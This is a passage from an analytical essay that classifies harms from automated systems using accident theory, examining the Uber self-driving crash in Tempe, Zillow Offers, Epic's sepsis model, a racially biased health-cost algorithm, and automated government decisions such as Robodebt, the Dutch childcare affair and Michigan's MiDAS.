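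The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found three contributing factors at ATG, which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

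The probable-cause statement lists the operator's distraction, an active failure, before the weaknesses at ATG, which were latent conditions. Because many people will remember only the first item, this order makes it easy to conclude that one bad employee caused an otherwise sound system to fail. The statement also plays down the software by omitting the lost tracking history and the braking rules. Yet the NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to ATG.

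The NTSB's decision to list the operator's inattention first can be defended, because she knew the rule against phones and would probably have prevented the death by paying attention. But Volvo's emergency braking, which ATG had switched off, would probably have prevented it too. Prosecutors also focused on the operator, charging her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

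Automation complacency is people's tendency to monitor an automated system poorly, typically because it seldom fails. The more reliable the system is, the less likely its operator is to notice a failure. Researchers had found the effect in simulated industrial control and air traffic control long before 2018. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida involving Tesla's Autopilot, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find better ways of detecting inattentive drivers. ATG told its operators to hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, partly to keep them alert, but it rarely checked that they did.

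It is less clear that complacency explains this operator's behaviour. Streaming a show deliberately breaks the rules, which people also do for other reasons. The cars may also have been too unreliable to encourage complacency. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a press report that the cars needed human intervention every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash. But that figure may not describe the Tempe route, and on this trip the car had just driven for 19 minutes without help. The operator's motive matters less for classifying the accident than the fact that ATG had already caught 18 other operators with phones. In Reason's terms, operator inattention was a type of failure that the company knew about, and this operator's inattention was one token of it.

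### The case for a system accident

No part of the car broke, and the driving system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip. It worked as its designers had specified. Each of the three features that contributed most to the death can be defended on its own.

An object's old track may be misleading once the system reclassifies it, because cars and bicycles move differently and the sensors may have picked up a new object. The delay protected against false alarms, which are common in a system under development. Braking hard for a hazard that isn't there can cause a crash, and in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving ATG's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable. A trained human is an obvious backup for experimental software.

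These features were dangerous together because the faulty path predictions used up the time in which the car could have braked gently, and the delay then left the emergency to an operator who was relying on the car and got no alert. Macrae calls this kind of sequence a "failure cascade", drawing on Perrow's ideas of complexity and coupling. Perrow's theory also fits the case of Volvo's brakes, a defence that ATG removed because it interfered with another system. Chance also played a part. According to a police calculation that Macrae cites, Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had walked another 2.1 feet.

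This is a fair description of the last six seconds, but a system accident also requires a combination that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. ATG had planned the most dangerous link here. It built in the delay partly to let the operator take over, so its engineers must have known that nobody would respond during that second if the operator was distracted. Perrow would call this interaction linear because it was part of the design. ATG overestimated how reliably operators would pay attention, and its own disciplinary records should have raised doubts.

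### Was the risk anticipated?

The NTSB found that ATG had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. If ATG had anticipated this risk, the case for a system accident would fail. But "anticipated" could also mean that ATG should have foreseen it. Elsewhere, the NTSB writes that pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks "should be" an anticipated risk when testing in cities. That is a judgement about what a careful company would expect, and hindsight can influence such judgements.

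ATG used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for pedestrians crossing illegally. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests, and ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but its engineers had written software that gave these pedestrians no goal.

It is less certain that anyone knew how the software would respond to a person pushing a bicycle. The NTSB cites no earlier memo or test result showing that the software kept changing its classification and losing the tracking history, so there is no equivalent of Michelson's report on Three Mile Island. Macrae does cite a press report that a manager warned, days before the crash, that ATG had more cars than it could properly monitor. Near misses had reportedly gone unreviewed for several days, including one in which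 a car drove on the pavement. These warnings were serious but too general to count as predictions of this failure.

ATG could have tested its software on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. It already had the course, dummies and cars, and it knew that pedestrians crossed where its software did not expect them. Thatcham's later test of the Volvo brakes shows that such a test was practical. But ATG did not require new software to pass a fixed set of track tests before using it on public roads. A test might still have missed the problem if the changes in how the software classified the pedestrian depended on the lighting or the angle of approach.

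Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash "was not an accident", because everything about it was predictable except the exact time and place. This goes too far, since the particular tracking failure may well have surprised ATG's engineers. But to take precautions, they only needed to expect that the software would sometimes mishandle a pedestrian while the operator was looking elsewhere. ATG could have guarded against this by keeping the second operator, checking the camera recordings or resolving the conflict with Volvo's brakes.

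### What later researchers added

Macrae used the crash to develop a general account of how AI systems fail. He collected 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB investigation, three safety reviews and four blog posts from Uber, and 23 press reports. He labelled every relevant factor in them, grouped the labels into broader concepts and compared these with existing theories of accidents. The result was a framework called SOTEC, after its five sources of risk:

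- **Structural:** how the parts of a system affect one another, as in the failure cascade.
- **Organisational:** weak supervision, expertise or regulation, such as the lack of a safety manager.
- **Technological:** limits of the equipment and software, such as the braking rules.
- **Epistemic:** gaps in what people know about the system, such as incidents that nobody had reviewed.
- **Cultural:** shared values and assumptions, such as the belief that operators would stay alert.

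The framework draws on Perrow for structural risk, Reason for organisational risk and Downer for epistemic risk, so it is useful as a checklist but does not help much in choosing between their explanations. The categories also overlap. Action suppression is an example of both structural and technological risk, and the failure to tell the operator about it is listed under organisational risk. Counting the factors in each category would therefore show little about which mattered most. Macrae describes the framework as provisional because he based it on a single case.

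His most important addition to the NTSB's account comes from the press reports. According to one, ATG set a target in November 2017 of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later removed the car's emergency braking to reduce sudden manoeuvres. Other reports described a plan to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. ATG justified the change as a safety measure, since sudden braking can surprise other drivers. But if comfort was the main reason, the braking rules are harder to defend as a sensible response to false alarms. Many of these reports relied on company insiders, so they are weaker evidence than the car's data.

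In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (2024), the systems engineer Sanjeev Appicharla looked specifically for latent conditions. He combined Reason's Swiss cheese model, which pictures defences as slices of cheese and an accident as a path through their holes, with the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, a long checklist of ways in which management can be "less than adequate". He found inadequate defences at every level from federal policy to operator training, and he attributed many of them to cognitive biases such as overlooking risks that do not come easily to mind. *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management* (Appicharla, 2025) turned the results into nine lessons for automated trains.

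Finding latent conditions after an accident is weak evidence that it should be classified as a latent-condition accident. Appicharla's claims about bias are even weaker, because they rest on published documents, which seldom reveal what individual engineers or officials were thinking.

He is right that the investigation had a gap. The NTSB did not examine the learning algorithms that classified objects, or ask whether the training data had left out people pushing bicycles. It explained why the software could not predict Herzberg's path when its classification of her kept changing, but not why the classification changed. If the training data contained few such people, that would be another latent condition, which a review of the data might have found.

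### Verdict

The Tempe crash was a latent-condition accident. Several earlier decisions made it possible, and ATG's managers could have recognised the danger of at least two: leaving one person to monitor the car and rarely checking whether that person was paying attention. They also had the authority to change both. The harm required several things to go wrong together, but ATG could have foreseen the combination in enough detail to prevent it. No one had time to intervene in the last second, but the company had been testing with lone operators for about five months and could have acted during that time.

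The crash was not an epistemic accident, because the belief that a lone operator would stay alert had little serious support. It resembles Perrow's calculated-risk accidents in that ATG knowingly gave up some emergency braking to avoid false alarms. But the company had no proper process for calculating the risk, and pedestrians in Tempe had not agreed to bear it.

The crash would count as both a latent-condition accident and a system accident if ATG's records showed that the same software had reliably tracked people pushing bicycles across a road in realistic night-time tests. The software's changing classifications of the pedestrian would then look like an interaction that careful engineers had searched for and missed, although the weak supervision of operators would still have been a recognisable danger.

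## Models used beyond what was tested: Zillow Offers, the Epic sepsis model and a health-cost proxy

The Tempe investigation did not determine whether Uber's training data included people pushing bicycles. If the data did not include them, Uber was using its software in a situation where nobody had shown that it worked. That would be a validation gap, which occurs when an organisation uses a model on people, prices or purposes for which nobody has shown it to be accurate. A model can have such a gap even if it passes every test its makers run.

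Validation gaps take three forms. Conditions may change after training, so that the training data no longer reflect them. An organisation may use the model at a site unlike the one where its developers built it. Or the quantity the model predicts may be a poor proxy for the one its users care about, so that even accurate predictions can mislead them. Each form has a well-documented case, though none is a pure example of its form.

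### Zillow Offers: buying at one's own estimate

Zillow is an American property website that publishes the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, made light repairs and resold them. In November 2021 it announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter (Zillow, 2021). According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so the write-down was roughly $31,000 per home bought.

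In February 2021, Zillow began inviting the owners of more than 500,000 homes to sell to it at their Zestimate, the price estimate shown on its website, subject to an inspection, according to Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021). A Zestimate that is 5% too high costs Zillow nothing if it is only displayed, but Zillow overpays if it buys the home at that price.

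The errors do not cancel out, because owners choose which offers to accept, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose a firm bids on 100 homes, each worth $400,000. Its model values half at $420,000 and half at $380,000, so its average error is zero. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept the high bids and refuse the low ones. The firm buys 50 homes and overpays by $20,000 on each, losing $1 million.

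The effect is weaker in practice because real owners are less certain of their home's value, and some will take a low offer for a quick sale. But only about 10% of serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it, so those who accepted could still have been disproportionately the ones Zillow offered too much. RealTrends (2021) described a house in Fountain Hills, Arizona, that had not sold after 25 days on the market at $342,000. Zillow paid $406,000 for it and later listed it at $364,000.

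The accuracy Zillow advertised was also for a different task. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the Zestimate a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. Many owners who want a cash offer have not listed their home, so the larger figure is often the relevant one. Even that figure is the error in estimating a home's current value, whereas Zillow Offers depended on the price the home would sell for three to six months later.

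### Was it the model or the decision to expand?

Zillow said prices had become unpredictable. In its letter to shareholders, which WRAL TechWire quoted, it blamed a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. It described its aim as being "a market maker, not a market risk taker", and had set itself a limit of 2% either side of breaking even on each home. It made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5 to 7% in the fourth.

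On Zillow's earnings call, chief financial officer Allen Parker explained that prices rose faster in the first half of the year than the company had forecast, and that it decided at the same time to buy homes more quickly (Zillow, 2021). In the second half, prices rose much more slowly, and the forecasts were now too high. Changing conditions created a gap between what Zillow had tested and what it faced. It had tested its approach on historical data and in many simulations, but it had not modelled price swings this large.

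Shareholders who sued Zillow gave a different account, which the federal court in Seattle summarised in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022). They alleged that Zillow was missing its purchase targets and falling behind competitors such as Opendoor, and that it responded with "Project Ketchup", systematically raising offers above the prices its algorithm and pricing analysts had suggested. These "overlays" averaged 4 to 8% between about June and August 2021. Anonymous employees gave Business Insider a similar account. One in southern California said Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives had wanted 50 to 60%, and that "No one pumped the brakes" (Inman, 2021). The 74% figure is hard to reconcile with the company's 10%, unless the two count different sellers or the employee's region was unusual.

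No court has decided who was right. The rulings in the appendix Zillow (2026) filed with the Supreme Court concern whether investors could sue as a group. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, and three weeks later the company agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle (Bishop, 2026). The settlement still needs court approval.

Both sides seem partly right. Overlays of 4 to 8% are about as large as the loss Zillow expected on each home, so without them it might have roughly broken even. But its margin fell by about 12 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters, and the overlays would account for only around half of that. The slowdown in prices presumably explains much of the rest, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Opendoor faced the same slowdown in Phoenix and kept selling homes for more than it had paid.

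Manually raising the offers in June made sense, because a 5.76% margin implied that Zillow was underestimating how fast prices were rising. More than doubling purchases at the same time, before the correction had been tested, is harder to defend. Homes take months to resell, so Zillow could not find out whether the correction was right until it owned thousands of them. Its forecasts were still poor after it had decided to close the business. Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster, and on better terms, than it had projected.

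### A feedback loop, but a visible one

Zillow's model, its purchasing targets and the housing market affected one another, which seems to fit Perrow's idea of a system accident. In one possible feedback loop, Zillow overpays for a house, the sale enters the records that its model learns from, and the next offer on that street is higher. An update in June 2021 that made the Zestimate react faster to market trends could have strengthened this loop. But Zillow bought 9,680 homes in a quarter, well under 1% of the roughly 1.5 million existing homes Americans buy in that time, so the loop could matter only in neighbourhoods where Zillow bought heavily. Neither the company's explanation nor the court's summary of the complaint mentions such a loop.

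The evidence is better for a feedback loop through the renovation business. Higher offers brought in more homes than contractors could keep up with, so Zillow held homes longer and relied more on its price forecasts. The company acknowledged the backlog and said that longer holding times increased its exposure. The investors added that Zillow had tried to recover its costs by paying contractors less, and that many turned down work as a result.

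This interaction was real but foreseeable, since a firm that raises its bids should expect to win more often and can count the homes waiting for repairs. The business was also not tightly coupled. Zillow could stop making new offers at any time, as it did in October, though it still had to complete the purchases already under contract.

The answer to question 2, whether anyone could have recognised the danger, is also yes. Zillow's second-quarter margin was nearly three times the limit the company had set for itself, and a forecast that is wrong by that much in one direction can be equally wrong in the other. But because the error was in the company's favour, it looked like good news. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, told an investment conference in September 2021 that rising prices explained a good part of the margin, but that some of the improvement was durable.

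Zillow Offers therefore counts as a latent-condition accident, with a strong element of calculated risk, since its managers knew they were betting on price forecasts. This classification rests mainly on the company's own statements, so it would hold even if the allegations about Project Ketchup were exaggerated. If records showed that Zillow's purchases had skewed its own model's forecasts in a way its analysts had looked for and missed, the case would count as both a latent-condition accident and a system accident.

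### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. This first version used fixed weights, which Epic had derived from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, so hospitals outside those systems were using a model derived entirely from other hospitals' patients.

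In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Of these hospitalisations, 2,552 involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

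With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Three numbers determine how many alerts were correct. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, was 33%. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly leaves alone, was 83%. Prevalence, the share of hospitalisations with sepsis, was 6.6%. Out of 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 would involve sepsis and the model would flag 22 of them. It would also flag 17% of the other 934, which is 159 false alarms. The share of correct alerts is therefore 22 out of 181, or 12%. The general formula is:

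correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A nurse would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, largely because few patients have it. If half of all patients had sepsis, the same model's alerts would be right about two-thirds of the time.

Epic replied that the analysis was hypothetical and left out the tuning hospitals need to do before switching the alerts on. The reply has some merit, because a hospital can choose a threshold that suits its staff. But changing the threshold only trades false alarms against missed cases, and doesn't affect how well the model ranks patients, which is what the AUC measures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version in outside studies, so at the low end the model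 did worse than chance.

The first version probably had problems besides the new site. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that its performance may have suffered because Epic used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the order may look accurate without giving the doctor any new information. They also mention that Epic judged the model against labels that were not clinical diagnoses of sepsis, which is a problem with the target.

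### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It has a different design, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic also changed the target to a standard clinical definition of sepsis based on infection and organ dysfunction. Local training and the new target both address validation gaps.

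Wong and colleagues tested the new version of the Epic sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, after each system had tuned the model to its own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported. The old version, run silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases.

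| Site and version | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 (2021 study) | 6.6% | 33% | 83% | 12% |
| Michigan, version 2 | 4.1% | 60% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University, version 2 | 6.4% | 60% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, version 2 | 3.5% | 60% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, version 2 | 1.8% | 60% | 96% | 20% |

At Michigan, the new version of the Epic sepsis model caught nearly twice the share of cases at the same specificity, but the share of alerts that were correct barely changed, mostly because sepsis was less prevalent in the newer study. At the 2021 prevalence, about 20% of the new version's alerts would have been correct. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

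These results are encouraging, with qualifications. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Because the alerts were live, they may also have prompted some of the tests and antibiotic orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look better than it is.

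The validation gap in the first version was a latent condition that both Epic and its customers could have recognised. Checking a model on a hospital's own patients was a known practice, and the Michigan team needed only records that the hospital already had. Hospitals could not fully inspect the model because Epic kept its details proprietary, but they could compare its scores with their patients' outcomes. The failure did not require an unforeseeable combination of faults. Epic's belief in its model had some support from three health systems, but not enough to make this an epistemic accident, because whether the model would work elsewhere was an obvious question.

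It is less clear that there was an accident. The Michigan study measured accuracy and did not count patients who died or recovered more slowly because of the model. Doctors were still looking for sepsis themselves, and a missed alert does harm mainly if they are less watchful because they expect the model to warn them. The "latent-condition" classification is therefore well supported as an explanation of the poor performance, but there is little evidence of how many patients were hurt. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, though its weakness had no longer been hidden since the Michigan study four years earlier.

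### Predicting cost in place of need

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses, appointments and coordination. Many choose the patients using software that gives each person a risk score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and did not use race as an input.

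The model predicted health costs well, and about equally well for Black and white patients. At a given score, the two groups went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. The hospital automatically identified anyone in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

This happens because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poverty and distrust of doctors keep some people from getting care. A model that learns to predict spending will learn this difference and rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one. The researchers estimated that Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff,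 and would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had had the same chance of selection.

The researchers then trained their own models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

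Finding the flaw in the health-cost model required questioning whether cost was the right thing to predict, and then comparing the model's scores with a direct measure of illness. Testing the cost predictions at every hospital in the country would not have revealed the flaw, because those predictions would have passed.

Researchers had known for decades that Black Americans receive less care, which was good reason to check for bias, and the hospital had the diagnoses needed to do so. The bias arose from combining unequal spending with a target based on spending, but anyone who knew that spending was unequal could have predicted the effect of that target. Speed played no part, since the bias went unnoticed for years.

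On the five questions, the health-cost proxy is a latent-condition accident, and the clearest of the three, because the people who chose cost as the target could have tested it with data they already had. The patients it passed over had no way of knowing that a score was involved. The choice of cost was understandable, and might even suggest an epistemic accident, because the target was common across the industry, insurers have legitimate reasons to predict it, and sicker people generally cost more. But the evidence linked cost to sickness only on average, and the software was deciding between individual patients.

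## Harm from systems that worked as designed: automated government decisions

The makers of the health-cost model had not checked what their target measured. Governments have made the same kind of error, sometimes after their own lawyers pointed it out. The governments' software did roughly what officials had asked for, so it is doubtful that the harm was an accident.

An accident is harm that the people in charge did not intend. A benefits agency that reclaims a real overpayment may cause hardship, but that hardship follows from the policy itself. A demand for a debt that never existed is different, because no government says it wants to collect such debts. Harm from an automated policy can therefore count as an accident if the policy would have served its own purpose better without that harm. It no longer counts as an accident if the agency learns that many of its demands are false and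 keeps sending them.

### Mistakes, accepted risks and broken rules

A harmful decision can be a mistake, an accepted risk or a violation. Somebody who makes a mistake believes something false, such as that a person's yearly income is a fair guide to what they earned in a given fortnight. Somebody who accepts a risk knows that the decision will probably hurt some people and judges that the benefit is worth it. A violation breaks a rule that the decision maker knows about. The same decision may start as a mistake, become an accepted risk when complaints arrive, and become a violation when officials continue after a lawyer says it is illegal.

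Reason's account covers all of them. He counted both errors and violations as unsafe acts, and defined a violation as a deliberate, though not necessarily blameworthy, departure from the practices that safety requires. He treated sabotage, where someone intends the harm, separately. He was thinking mostly of workers who take short cuts, but an official who leaves a legal warning out of a cabinet paper also commits a violation. The omission is a latent condition too, because its effect may stay hidden until the first letters go out a year later.

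Perrow's "calculated risk" covers accepted risks. He had no separate category for violations, but harm caused by knowingly breaking the rules cannot be a normal accident in his sense.

Under the five questions, a case is classified the same way whether officials overlooked a recognisable danger, weighed it or concealed it, so the classification alone is not enough to choose a remedy. Better testing would catch a danger that officials had overlooked, but it would do little if they already knew about it.

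Of the four systems below, only the Dutch one used machine learning. Australia's and Michigan's applied fixed rules, and England's was a statistical formula that its makers published. The fixed-rule cases are useful because anyone with access could have read the rule. If an agency fails to stop a rule that takes one sentence to explain, the opacity of trained models cannot be the only reason automated decisions go wrong.

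### Robodebt: a year's earnings spread over every fortnight

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the yearly earnings employers reported to the tax office with the earnings people declared each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the recorded period of employment, which was often the whole year, and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. But the law based each payment on what the person had actually earned in that fortnight.

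Suppose a single person without children earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year (all sums are in Australian dollars). The job ends, and the person spends the other 13 fortnights on Newstart, the unemployment benefit, with no earnings. Under the September 2017 rates listed by YourLifeChoices, the full benefit was $538.80 a fortnight. Recipients could earn $104 a fortnight before losing any of it. They then lost 50 cents for each dollar earned up to $254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that.

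The person's $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that the benefit should have been lower by 0.5 × $150 + 0.6 × $746, which is $522.60.

| | True figures | Averaged figures |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $538.80 | $16.20 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,004.40 | $210.60 |

The false debt is the difference between the two totals, $6,793.80. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to $7,473.18, more than the person ever received.

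The errors from averaging do not cancel out, because people mostly claim benefits when they are earning little. Their yearly average therefore tends to be higher than what they earned in the fortnights when they claimed. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reported on Austaxpolicy that only about 5% of Newstart recipients with earnings had a stable income over a whole year.

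Deanna Amato brought the test case that led the government to admit the scheme was unlawful. *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019) sets out the facts agreed by both sides. Amato had received $2,882.20 in Austudy, a student benefit, between April and June 2012. DHS averaged her café wages over the whole financial year and in March 2018 demanded $3,215.38, including a penalty. It wrote to an address she had left about three years before, and carried on after one letter came back marked "return to sender". She found out in January 2019, after the government had taken her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. After she sued, DHS used its legal powers to get records from her employer and bank. The records showed that DHS had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by about $485 overall.

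### What officials removed, and what they knew

The government already matched tax and benefit records before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the Royal Commission's overview, explains that when the records didn't match, a compliance officer would review the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to give details. DHS handled about 20,000 such files a year, choosing those most likely to involve large overpayments. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little human involvement as possible, because the predicted savings depended on it. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

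DHS later brought people back into the process, with little effect. Human reviewers are a weak defence if their instructions require the same answer as the software. A compliance officer made the final decision in Amato's case, but as Brumby-Rendell describes, the instructions barred officers from relying on reported income unless the department had already verified it, while allowing them to rely on the averaged figure.

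In November 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to the Law Society Journal, there is no evidence that DSS passed this advice on to DHS. But DHS must have known the gist, since its February 2015 minute to ministers reported that DSS thought the scheme needed new legislation. Within weeks, the cabinet proposal said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

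DHS had a different warning from the 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of the people contacted got in touch. It could therefore expect to use averaging on most of the rest. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of the people in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging.

One defence that did operate was the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government. The Ombudsman began an inquiry in January 2017, but officials misled it. The Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017) attributed many of the problems to poor planning, testing and risk management. The Ombudsman also accepted that the scheme was lawful, and DHS resumed the scheme, which it had paused. It continued until the government's chief legal adviser found fault with averaging in September 2019.

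It took much longer to establish whether anyone had knowingly broken a rule. The judge who approved a first settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that senior people had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then made thousands of internal documents public. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) concluded that two of the six people investigated had acted corruptly. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had told DSS officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, though he knew averaging would be central to it. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities and referred neither person for prosecution, because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal court.

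The two inquiries disagree about Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him, partly because this was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission and ministers had to rely on their departments. Perrow defended the American nuclear regulator in much the same way, on the grounds that it received more reports than it could analyse. This defence is stronger for a minister with 51 proposals than for the officials who wrote this proposal.

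A federal judge approved the final Robodebt settlement in June 2026. The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly $751 million from 381,000 of them (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Some deaths were connected to the demands, and the settlement includes a category for people who became mentally ill after such a death. The government will pay up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, on top of $112 million from 2021. The New Daily (2026) reported that about 125,000 people have registered and that the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion.

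### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a childcare allowance, used a risk model to choose which applications to check for errors and fraud. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality.

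Later inquiries criticised the use of nationality more than any other upstream choice. The authority did not need this information to decide who qualified. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), it should have removed dual nationality from its records in 2014. In May 2018 it still held dual nationality data on more than 1.4 million people. The data protection regulator called this unlawful and discriminatory, and the GDPR Enforcement Tracker records a fine of €2.75 million.

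The regulator's ruling came after the harm, but there had been warnings inside the authority. In 2017 one of its senior lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The national ombudsman also criticised the group's treatment that year.

Several defences were missing. Dutch News (2021), reporting on research by Amnesty International, says the authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model. Officials who checked the selected applications saw a high score but no reasons for it. Appeals did not help much, because until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the authority's strict reading of the law. Under that reading, a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs might have to repay a whole year's allowance, often many thousands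 of euros.

That repayment rule probably did more financial damage than the model. The model affected who came under suspicion, so it accounts for much of the discrimination. But the rule would have ruined families even if the authority had picked them at random. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* concentrates on the model, and a reader could conclude that a fairer model would have prevented the affair.

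The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The regulator found that "very little has changed" in the government's wider use of algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination was still urging the government to stop large-scale data-driven profiling for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

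### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process unemployment claims. MiDAS could accuse a claimant of fraud and decide the case without human involvement. A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in under two years, and that 93% of the findings the state reviewed were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) made clear that the computer had decided these cases, so the figure is not an error rate for all unemployment claims. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

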